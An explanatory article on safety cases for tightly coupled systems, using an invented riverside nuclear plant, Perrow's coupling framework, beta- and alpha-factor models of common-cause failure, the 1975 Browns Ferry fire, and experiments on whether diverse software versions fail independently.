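# Safety cases for tightly coupled systems: shared causes of failure and design bases set below hazard estimates

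## Tightly coupled systems, safety cases and design bases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. British regulators require one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, among other hazardous installations. Two errors in these arguments matter most where the parts of a system affect one another quickly. The author may count safeguards as separate when a single event could disable several of them, or may plan for a worst event smaller than one that scientists have already described in print.

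A hypothetical small nuclear station beside a river has both faults. Its fuel gives off heat even after a shutdown, so an electric pump has to keep water moving over it. The pump normally runs on grid power, but if the grid fails, either of two backup generators can drive it alone. A five-metre wall keeps the river out. The operator describes all this in a document and concludes that the fuel will stay cool in any foreseeable event. Every measurement in the document may be correct, but both generators are in the same basement, and a geologist has published evidence that the river once flooded to six and a half metres.

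### Coupling and complexity

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow classified technologies by how their parts interact and how tightly those parts are coupled. He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He wrote in a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, that four failures combined there and over half the core melted, although the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

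In a tightly coupled system, the parts affect one another quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. Perrow lists four signs of tight coupling: processing cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there are few spare supplies, equipment or staff. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order or use another method. They can also often find substitutes and buffers that nobody planned, whereas a tightly coupled system has only those its designers built in, so it has no backup for failures they did not foresee.

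The other dimension is interactive complexity. When something fails in a linear system, people can see what broke and what it will affect next. In a complex system, parts are close together, share connections and feed back on one another, and operators can observe their state only indirectly. Two small failures can then combine in a way that nobody anticipated. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is an example of a complex system. The two dimensions give a grid of four cells, shown here with one of Perrow's examples in each.

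| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers understand what is happening, but they cannot isolate the failure, and other parts fail too. A university is full of unexpected interactions, which Perrow remarks that people there value, and it survives them because it has time to replace an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A nuclear plant has both unexpected interactions and little time to respond to them, and Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable.

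Neither dimension has a unit, and Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgement. A system's position can change. In his account, the air traffic system became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible.

The invented plant belongs in the same cell as the real nuclear plants. Its generators share a basement, which is an example of proximity and common-mode connections, two of Perrow's marks of complexity. But a flood that disables two generators is much easier to understand than the accident at Three Mile Island, and Perrow might well have classed it as a component failure accident, his term for the much more common, preventable kind. Tight coupling makes the flood dangerous under either classification, because once the pump stops, the staff have only until the fuel overheats to act.

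### The safety case

The operator's document is a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) repeat the usual definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Because the claim is limited to that application and environment, a sound case for a plant beside a quiet river provides little evidence about the safety of an identical plant on a stormy coast.

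*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation for its own inspectors, says that a safety case should lead from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. The regulator's example is that the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence is facts such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the facts to the claim. It may hold only under certain assumptions and in a certain context, which the safety case should state.

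Some authors draw this structure as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York devised a notation for the purpose, Goal Structuring Notation, in the early 1990s. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a goal is a claim and a solution is a reference to an item of evidence. A context limits the scope of a claim. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A fragment of the invented plant's safety case could look like this:

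- Goal 1: The pump keeps running when the grid supply fails.
- Assumption, applying to Goal 1: The river never rises above five metres.
- Goal 2, supporting Goal 1: At least one of the two backup generators starts and runs on demand.
- Solution, supporting Goal 2: Monthly start-test records for both generators.

The argument is the step from Goal 2 to Goal 1. An author can state this step explicitly by placing a fifth element, a strategy such as "argument by redundancy of supply", between the two goals.

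The fragment already contains both of the plant's faults. The test records show that each generator starts in a dry basement, but they are no evidence of what happens when the basement is flooded. In this notation, an assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it and need not be repeated, so someone who reviews only the generator tests may never see the five-metre assumption about the river. The Safety-Critical Systems Club cautions that documenting an argument in the notation does not establish that the argument is true.

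Safety cases began in British nuclear licensing. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing pile at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) links it to the Nuclear Installations Act of that year, under which a plant needs a licence to operate. A standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

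Disasters led other industries to adopt safety cases. In 1974 several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped from a chemical plant at Flixborough in England after a badly executed modification, and the explosion killed 28 people. The government's safety executive set up an expert committee, whose thinking influenced the European directive that followed the 1976 disaster at Seveso in Italy. From 1984 British manufacturers with dangerous inventories had to write a safety report on the major accidents their sites could suffer. Offshore oil followed only after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases, and the regulator then applied them to the whole offshore industry. Britain's railways came under a similar regime. In defence, ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of a Ministry of Defence toolkit, describes goal structures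 as a way to explain how the available evidence bears on a top-level claim. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have more recently included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

In the British regimes Wilkinson describes, the operator writes the case and an independent regulator challenges it. The operator has to show that it has reduced the risks as low as is reasonably practicable, a test that takes cost into account. Wilkinson, an official in Australia's offshore safety administration, thought that most of the benefit came from preparing the case. He cites an operator who decided to move the living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge, and another who found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent some £6 million on changes. These individual examples, from someone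 who favoured the approach, show that writing a safety case can uncover a hazard, but not how often it misses one. Wilkinson also concedes that some well-run installations submitted poor cases, and that some poor installations submitted cases that made conditions look better than they were.

### Design basis and hazard estimate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a facility's design basis as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, by established criteria, so that the facility can withstand them within authorized limits. The design basis of the invented plant in the example includes floods of up to five metres and may also include the loss of grid power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Design-basis accident* applies the idea to accidents that a plant must be able to withstand without losing the systems that public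 health and safety depend on.

A beyond-design-basis event is more severe than the events in the design basis, or different in kind. At the invented plant, a six-metre flood would be one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Beyond design-basis accidents* uses the term for accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. The classification therefore depends on a judgement about likelihood made at the time of the design, and new evidence can overturn that judgement even though the wall stays the same height. Engineers still analyse such events, according to the commission, to find out what a design can withstand.

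A hazard estimate states how severe an external event could be at a site, with or without a probability. The geologist's estimate of six and a half metres has no probability. *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a public explainer from the US Geological Survey, gives an estimate with a probability for the Big Piney river. The Survey's hydrologists are 90 percent sure that the flood with a 1-percent chance in any year would raise the river to between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. That flood could therefore overtop a 21-foot wall by nearly two feet. An engineer who reads only the single best figure from such a study would miss that possibility.

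The 1 percent is an annual exceedance probability, the chance that an event of at least a given size occurs in one year. The familiar name "100-year flood" suggests a schedule, and rivers keep none. As USGS's *100 year flood* puts the arithmetic, a million years would bring about 10,000 such events, and two can arrive in successive years. The chance of at least one over a longer period follows from the chance of escaping every year in turn. If *p* is the annual exceedance probability and *n* the number of years, it is

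1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

provided that *p* stays constant and that one year's flood has no bearing on the next. With *p* at 0.01, the result is 26 percent over a 30-year mortgage and about 33 percent over 40 years of plant operation. With *p* at 0.0001, 40 years give about 0.4 percent. An annual figure that sounds small can thus leave an installation with an even chance of trouble, or nearly, if it runs for long enough.

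### Redundancy and defence in depth

Redundancy means having more than one item able to do the same job, such as two diesel generators where one would suffice. Designers who fear that identical items will fail together add diversity, for example by replacing one of the generators with a gas turbine from another manufacturer. The IAEA describes diversity as two or more independent, redundant systems with different attributes, which reduce the possibility of common-cause failure, the failure of several components from one shared cause. This definition requires the systems to be independent, and an equipment list with two machines on it does not show that they are.

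Defence in depth extends the idea from spare parts to successive barriers, so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. The Office for Nuclear Regulation uses five levels. The examples on the right come from the invented plant, with a few additions.

| Level | Purpose | At the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures through design | The flood wall |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | A river gauge with an alarm, and an early shutdown |
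| 3 | Control faults within the design basis | The two backup generators |
| 4 | Control severe conditions beyond the design basis | A portable pump in a shed on the site |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release of radioactivity | A plan to evacuate the nearest villages by road |

A six-metre flood passes over the wall, fills the basement, reaches the shed and cuts the road. Even if the gauge and the shutdown work perfectly, the fuel still needs cooling afterwards.

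Official texts differ on how independent the levels of protection need to be. The IAEA describes the levels as consecutive and independent, and treats their independent effectiveness as a necessary element of defence in depth. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for independence "as far as practicable" and tells inspectors to consider events that could defeat several barriers at once. The British wording seems more realistic, since all the barriers at a plant share at least the site, and it still requires the operator to show that the levels are as independent as practicable. Usage of the term also varies. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a study for the US regulator, found that people had not always used or defined it consistently.

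The invented plant raises two questions about real plants: when are their barriers less independent than the safety case claims, and when is the worst event assumed in the design smaller than one already published? A plant can have either fault without the other. Its generators may all draw on the same contaminated fuel even though the flood wall is high enough, or they may be in separate buildings behind a wall that is too low. But the two faults often occur together, because a flood above the design basis is itself a shared cause of failure that reaches every barrier relying on the wall.

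## Common-cause failure and the arithmetic of redundancy

A backup generator is useful only if it works when the first generator has failed. If each of two generators fails on one demand in a hundred, and the failures are independent, meaning that one generator's failure does not change the other's chance of failing, we can multiply the probabilities to find that both fail on one demand in ten thousand. Often the failures are not independent, because whatever stopped the first generator, such as bad fuel, may have stopped the second as well. Both then fail more often than the multiplication predicts. Dependence can occasionally help. Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, mention two machines that heat or shake each other, so that one runs in better conditions while the other is down for repair.

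### Common-cause failure and its neighbours

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components, within a short time, from one shared cause. Rausand collects definitions from different industries, which differ on the details. A nuclear definition from 2004 requires the failures to exist at the same time, or nearly so, as a direct result of the shared cause. NASA's 2002 guide counts failures during the same mission. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 also requires that the failures cause the whole system to fail.

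How close together the failures must be depends on how soon somebody would notice the first one. Rausand's example is a room of gas detectors where rising humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, but the failures may come far apart. If technicians test the detectors once a year, the last one can fail months after the first and still leave the room unprotected. For safety instruments, Lundteigen and Rausand therefore proposed in 2007 that the failures should fall within the same test interval.

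Engineers sometimes use "common-mode failure" to mean common-cause failure, but strictly it means that components fail in the same way. Two generators that both fail to start have failed in the same mode, even if one has a flat battery and the other a broken fuel pump. A flood could short-circuit one generator and block the air intake of the other, which is one cause and two modes. A single point of failure is one component whose loss stops the system, like the only cooling pump at the invented plant. In a cascade, the first failure raises the load on other parts or removes their support, so that they fail in turn. Smith and Watson's 1980 criteria, which Rausand lists, exclude cascades from common-cause failure. The distinction affects the remedy. A larger second generator might survive the extra load when the first one stops, but its size would not protect it from a flood.

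### Root causes and coupling factors

A shared cause has two parts. The root cause explains why a component failed, and the coupling factor explains why several components failed the same way. If a supplier delivers diesel with water in it, the water is the root cause and a shared fuel tank is the coupling factor. With separate tanks and separate deliveries, a contaminated delivery would stop only one generator. Rausand remarks that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, and the invented plant's two generators have many.

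| What the generators share | How one cause could stop both | A way to weaken the link |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The same weak part cracks in each machine | Buy one machine of a different make |
| Location | A fire or flood fills the basement | Put the machines in separate buildings |
| Maintenance | One technician makes the same wrong adjustment twice | Use different technicians on different days |
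| Environment | Hot, dusty air wears out both machines | Give each machine its own filtered air supply |
| Support system | Contaminated fuel reaches both from one tank | Use separate tanks and deliveries |

Each measure reduces the risk from one shared cause of failure and may leave the others unchanged. Two generators of different makes in the same basement would still flood together.

### The beta factor

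The most widely used numerical model represents all shared causes with a single parameter, the beta factor (β). If a component fails on demand with probability *Q*, β is the fraction of *Q* that comes from causes the component shares with its redundant partners. The model assumes that a shared cause always disables all the components, so they fail together with probability β*Q*, and each also fails on its own with probability (1 − β)*Q*.

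Safety engineers call each complete set of redundant equipment, for example a pump with its valves and power supply, a train. If a system has *m* trains and any one is enough, its probability of failure is approximately

β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]^*m*

Suppose that each train fails on demand with probability 0.01. If three trains fail independently, the system loses all three once in a million demands. With a beta factor of 0.1, the probability of losing all three to a shared cause is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. Independent failures add only 0.009³, which is less than one in a million.

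| Number of trains | Probability of system failure if independent | Probability of system failure if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010007 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100001 |

Assuming independence understates the three-train system's failure probability by a factor of a thousand. Adding a fourth train reduces that probability by less than a tenth of one percent, because the common-cause term, β*Q*, does not depend on the number of trains. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce it about tenfold. An operator with money for another generator in the basement would therefore do better to spend it on making the existing ones less alike.

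Dependence also changes what a failed test implies about the remaining equipment. When a monthly test finds one of two generators dead, the chance that the other is dead too would be 1 in 100 if failures were independent, but it is about 11 in 100 with a beta factor of 0.1. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how software for probabilistic safety assessment, which combines component failures into an estimate of accident risk, handles such a finding. The analyst can leave the other trains' probabilities alone, treat those trains as certainly failed, or recalculate their probabilities given the failure already found. A successful test of the remaining trains can justify returning to the lower figure. These choices affect how a regulator grades an operator's mistakes. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an increased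 potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of a deficiency's risk significance.

The fourth train appears useless partly because the beta-factor model assumes that each failure event disables either one component or all of them, as Rausand points out. A real fault might stop two trains out of four, in which case the extra trains would matter. Lowering β while keeping the total failure rate fixed also raises the modelled rate of independent failures. Removing a shared fuel tank, for example, should reduce the generators' total failure rate, and Rausand warns that in practice people often forget to correct for this.

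Few installations see enough common-cause failures to measure their own beta factor, so many analysts estimate it with checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as separation, diversity and staff competence. It gives a value between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic units that process signals, and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The British nuclear industry's standard method scores eight factors, including safety culture. A good part of these estimates is structured opinion, and Rausand doubts that anyone can easily confirm statistically how the scores relate to the beta factor, because common-cause failures are rare.

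### The alpha factors

The alpha-factor model allows for partial failures. Take a group of *m* similar components and count the events in which at least one of them failed. Then αₖ is the fraction of those events in which exactly *k* components failed, so α₁ covers single failures, α₂ covers pairs, and so on. The alphas add up to 1. Bäckström and colleagues give the formula

Qₖ = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (αₖ / αₜ) × Qₜ

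where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ

Here Qₜ is the total failure probability of one component, and Qₖ is the probability that a particular set of *k* components fails together from a shared cause. Q₁ is the probability of an independent failure. C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other *k* − 1 members of the set from the remaining *m* − 1 components.

Suppose that the records for groups of three pumps contain 100 failure events. In 95 of them one pump failed, in three of them two pumps failed, and in two of them all three failed. The alphas are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The 100 events involved 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 pump failures, six of them in triple failures. If a pump fails, the chance that it is part of a triple failure is therefore 6 in 107, or 5.6 percent. α₃ is only 2 percent because it is a share of events, not of pump failures. Multiplying it by *k* and dividing by αₜ converts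 one share into the other. If Qₜ is 0.01, all three pumps fail together with probability 0.00056.

This version of the formula assumes that the crew tests all the pumps at the same time. Many plants stagger their tests: the crew tests one pump on schedule and checks the others only if it has failed. A triple failure can then come to light at any of three scheduled tests, and a single failure at only one. Triple failures are already three times as likely to enter the record, so the formula must not multiply by *k* again. NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's guide to modelling common-cause failures, has a separate formula for staggered testing:

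Qₖ = αₖQₜ / C(m − 1, k − 1)

The same alphas now give 0.0002 for the triple failure, a little over a third of the earlier figure. An analyst who does not know how the crews tested their pumps could easily be wrong by that much.

The alphas are estimated from records of real failures. According to the NRC, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search US plants' event reports and equipment failure records for common-cause events and code them in a database. Countries also share failure data through the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE). Bäckström and colleagues report that the exchange's cause codes are used for qualitative study, and that operator and maintenance errors account for a large share of the events. To turn counts into parameters, analysts usually start with a general estimate based on many kinds of component and update it with data for one kind. When there are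 few data for that kind, the result stays close to the starting estimate.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled systems that were supposed to back each other up. According to *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, a critique by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, a worker had been using a candle flame to check for air leaks along cable trays. The trays ran through the cable spreading room, directly below the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared. The fire spread from there through openings in the wall into the reactor building. By the NRC's account, staff did not recognise how far it had spread beyond the wall until it had significantly damaged control cables for both units.

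The NRC's *Safety Evaluation for Operation of Browns Ferry, Units 1 and 2* records substantial fire damage to power, control and instrumentation wiring. Beyond Nuclear, a campaign group, reports that more than 1,600 cables, in 117 conduits and 26 trays, burned within the first hour, and that 628 of them were safety-related. It adds that the automatic fire suppression failed because the fire destroyed its power cables. Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, states that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. The NRC refers more cautiously to the control circuits for "many of the systems" that could have served Unit 1.

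Both reactors shut down and neither core melted. At Unit 1 the operators opened relief valves by remote control to lower the pressure so that a condensate booster pump could push water into the reactor, and the control-rod drive pumps supplied more. The reactor thus depended on everyday plant equipment, outside the emergency systems where designers had concentrated their redundancy. Unit 2 kept one of its own cooling systems for the first hour and later switched to its normal shutdown cooling. Beyond Nuclear quotes an official who attributed the escape to "sheer luck". The NRC's account gives more credit to the operators, who improvised successfully but relied on equipment that the fire had left usable.

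This could happen even with every emergency pump in working order. The coupling factor was the route of the cables, so tests of each pump, and even a careful estimate of how often similar pumps fail together, would have missed the danger. Lochbaum concludes that, in general, a common cause can defeat several barriers in a defence-in-depth design. His organisation's *Fire When Not Ready* compares Browns Ferry with Fukushima, where an earthquake cut the off-site power supply and a tsunami then disabled the on-site emergency power.

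The NRC's special review group thought the faults in the plant's design were easier to see after the fire. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) note that the construction permit dated from 1966 and the operating licence review from 1970–72, and that many things now evident had not been evident then. This is partly fair, but the first federal fire-protection rule for nuclear plants dates from February 1971, while the licence review was under way, according to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The rule required designers to place important equipment so as to minimise the effects of fire. Guidance on the physical independence of electrical systems followed in February 1974, more than a year before the fire. By the day of the fire, regulators had already written down the principle that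 backup circuits need separation, but this plant's cables followed an older design.

### What the parameters miss

Common-cause failures are so rare that there are few data on any particular kind. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) cites 434 events in the US database from 1997 through 2020. That is about 18 a year across the country's nuclear plants, and analysts then divide them by component type, failure mode and sometimes system. For an unusual pump, analysts therefore use alpha factors estimated from other pumps or from components in general. They may also use data from groups of a different size, in which case someone has to judge how many pumps would have failed in a group of four when the record shows two failures in a group of two.

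The formulas also assume that every component in a group has the same failure probability and that every pair is equally likely to fail together. If two generators are in a basement and a third is on a hill, the basement pair is the most likely to fail together in a flood, but a standard alpha-factor model gives all three pairs the same probability of failing together. Bäckström and colleagues describe an older alternative, the basic parameter model, in which the analyst assigns a separate probability to each combination of components. This model can account for the generators' different locations, but it needs extra probabilities that event records can seldom supply.

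The choice of which components to group matters as much as the numbers used within each group. An NRC report describes a group as components with a high potential to fail together, usually ones similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A group usually consists of identical pumps or valves within one system. The emergency cooling systems at Browns Ferry used different equipment, so an analyst could put them in different groups, apply a reasonable beta factor within each, and then multiply the results as if the systems were independent. The two reactors would normally have separate models as well. The NRC report gives revised guidance on choosing groups and on failures that affect more than one unit, and recommends further research on both. *Common-Cause Component Group Modeling Issues* lists components that belong to several groups at once as a related unsolved problem.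 However, the NRC report also warns that uncertainty in the models sometimes leads analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

An ordinary alpha factor combines design errors, worn parts, careless maintenance and floods into one ratio, so an operator who has just waterproofed a room cannot tell how much lower the ratio should be. In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, O'Connor and Mosleh proposed a version of the model that treats causes separately. The causal alpha factor method that Wishart and colleagues review sorts causes into five groups: component, design, environment, human and other. The method was originally a tool for assessing actual events, whose causes inspectors can often identify.

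The results so far are discouraging. About a quarter of the method's published parameters have an error factor above 20, and 5 percent have one above 10,000. An error factor is usually the ratio of the 95th-percentile estimate to the median, so a parameter with a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 20 could plausibly be 0.02. Wishart and colleagues would treat any parameter that uncertain as undetermined and leave it out of future data sets.

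The US database allows one cause per event, but failures rarely have only one. In an example from its manual, a pump fails in high humidity after a steam leak because maintenance staff had not properly sealed its control cabinet. The database would normally record the humidity, which is the cause an operator can do least about. Coding is also inconsistent. One common-cause event is coded as a construction error in its group record but as an inadequate procedure in the records of its two individual failures.

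Even so, the difference between extreme environmental stress and the average cause is too large to dismiss as bad coding. From 2006 through 2020, the database has 21 common-cause events due to extreme environmental stress and about 64 independent failures with the same cause. For a pair of components, this gives an α₂ of 0.219, compared with an average of 0.0205 for all causes. Under the formula for simultaneous tests, the partner also fails in about 36 percent of a component's failures from extreme environments, compared with about 4 percent for all causes. With only 21 events, the exact ratio may well change. But one would expect the share to be higher for extreme environments, because a flood, for example, can reach both components at once.

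### Modelling the hazard and limiting the claim

Wishart and colleagues conclude that, because extreme environmental events do not strike components at random, analysts should take them out of the alpha factors and model them as consequences of a particular hazard, such as a flood or debris in a cooling-water intake. Practitioners already do this for many fires and floods. Rausand calls it explicit modelling. The shared cause appears in the model as its own event, and a beta or alpha factor covers only the remaining causes, which are too numerous to list. In one of his examples, two pressure sensors read from the same pipe connection, and the model has separate entries for a blocked connection, a calibration mistake affecting both sensors, and the random failure of each sensor.

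The invented plant shows how much the explicit event can matter. Suppose that its two generators each fail on 1 percent of demands, with a beta factor of 0.1, and that one loss of grid power in 500 comes with a flood over the wall. The flood stops both generators for certain. The plant then loses all backup power in

0.002 × 1 + 0.998 × 0.00108 ≈ 0.0031

of grid failures, or about one in 325, and the flood accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total. A third generator in the basement would lower the figure only to 0.0030. Moving one of the existing generators to high ground would bring it down to about 0.0011, since a flood would then leave one machine with a 99 percent chance of working.

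The weak point of this calculation is the one in 500. Someone has to estimate how often the flood comes, and the geologist's evidence gave a height without a probability. If analysts remove floods from the alpha factors and then have no flood model, or have one that covers only floods up to the height of the wall, the total leaves out the hazard. The proposal to separate hazards such as floods from the alpha factors seems right, but it makes a safety case depend more heavily on a complete list of hazards. Wishart, of the electricity industry's research institute EPRI, and Kiper and Beckton, of the reactor supplier Westinghouse, acknowledge that suitable hazard models for individual plants may need further research.

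Physical separation reduces the actual dependence between redundant components, whichever model is used to estimate it. After the Browns Ferry fire, US regulators introduced a prescriptive fire code, known as Appendix R, so that no single fire could take away a control room's ability to shut the reactor down safely. Such a rule protects a plant only if somebody checks that the cables comply, and NIRS accuses the NRC of overlooking violations of the code when it approved the restart of Browns Ferry Unit 1. Diversity addresses a different source of dependence, the shared design. Engineers have tried it with machines from different makers and with software versions written by separate teams.

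The remaining safeguard is a limit on the reliability that designers may claim for a redundant system. The beta-factor model provides such a limit if its users accept a minimum plausible value for β. The IEC 61508 checklist never gives sensors a β below 1 percent. If each sensor fails on one demand in 100, the designer therefore cannot claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, however many sensors are installed.

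Testing alone could hardly justify claiming a very low failure probability. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in a million demands, its operator would need about three million demands in a row without a failure. Monthly tests over 40 years provide 480. Passing all 480 would support a claim of no more than roughly one failure in 160 demands at the same confidence. Any stronger claim has to rest on data from other plants or on the assumption that the trains fail independently.

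## Whether diverse designs fail independently

Design diversity, in which separate teams build the same item in different ways, is meant to make that assumption of independence true. It is most tempting for software because a program does not wear out, but every copy gives the same wrong answer to the same input. Running two copies on two computers therefore protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program.

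In N-version programming, N versions of a program receive the same inputs and a voter passes on the majority answer. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that a manager can keep the development teams apart and let differences arise naturally, or can force differences, for example by prescribing different programming languages or test methods.

The reliability calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. Under this assumption, if three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a million (3 × 0.001²), so voting makes failures more than 300 times rarer.

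According to *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), this kind of arithmetic led some engineers to propose accepting a test result whenever two versions agreed, without checking that it was right, and even buying software by mail order from hobbyists. Diverse software was already in use. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

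### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide whether an imaginary missile defence system should launch an interceptor, by checking radar points against 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

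Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 of the million cases, two or more versions failed together. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, about 126 such cases would have been expected. More than half of the 1,255 involved at least three versions, and in two cases eight versions failed at once.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem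 are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* replies that they misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence had failed for this problem and might or might not fail for others.

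Littlewood and colleagues also report, from the same data, that the three-version systems that could be built from the 27 programs were on average about ten times more reliable than a single version. The average version failed about 700 times in the million cases, so the average trio failed roughly 70 times. If the versions had failed independently, the average trio would have failed about once. Some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

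### Difficulty that varies from input to input

A year before the experiment was published in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why separate development does not make programs fail independently. They consider the population of programs that programmers might write for a specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the fraction of those programs that fail on it, which later authors call the difficulty of the input.

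If we pick one program at random and give it a random input, it fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty over the inputs that occur in use. Now pick a second program without regard to the first. On a particular input *x*, the two choices are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). Averaged over all inputs, this gives E[θ²]. The variance of a quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

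P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The independence premise predicts the term (E[θ])². The variance is the error in that prediction. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult.

Suppose that 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail, and that each of the remaining 1 percent causes one program in ten to fail. The average difficulty is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be 0.001² = 0.000001. The actual probability is the mean of the squared difficulty, 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is a hundred times higher. The difference, 0.000099, is the variance of the difficulty.

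| | One version fails | Both of two fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| If failures were independent | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| With 1 percent hard inputs | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00028 |

A majority vote among three versions therefore makes failures three to four times rarer, whereas it would make them more than 300 times rarer if the versions failed independently. When one version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that a second version fails on it rises from 0.001 to 0.1. For two versions, a beta factor of 0.1 would give the same result.

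Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they tried distributions they thought plausible. In one of these, the average version failed on two in 10,000 inputs. A majority vote among five versions reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicted a reduction of more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion inputs took 17 versions, not the five that the formula predicted. Extra versions can even do harm, because if more than half of all programmers would get some input wrong, a larger panel of versions is more likely to have a wrong majority on it.

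The result is an average over all the pairs of versions that the teams might have written. A particular pair can do better. For example, two versions whose faults affect entirely different inputs never fail together. But a developer cannot know in advance whether a pair will do better, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that nobody can measure θ for a new program without commissioning many versions.

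The same mathematics applies to machines. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a 1987 model by Hughes in which operating environments take the place of inputs. If one of two similar pumps has failed, the environment is probably stressful, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, which a flooded basement approaches, every environment stops either all the pumps or none, and the second pump adds no protection.

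### When diversity beats independence

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both teams draw their programs from the same population, so they find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If *a*(*x*) is the difficulty of an input under one method and *b*(*x*) its difficulty under the other, then

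P(both fail) = E[*a*] × E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. Two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent exactly when the covariance is negative. This is possible in theory, since one method can be strong where the other is weak.

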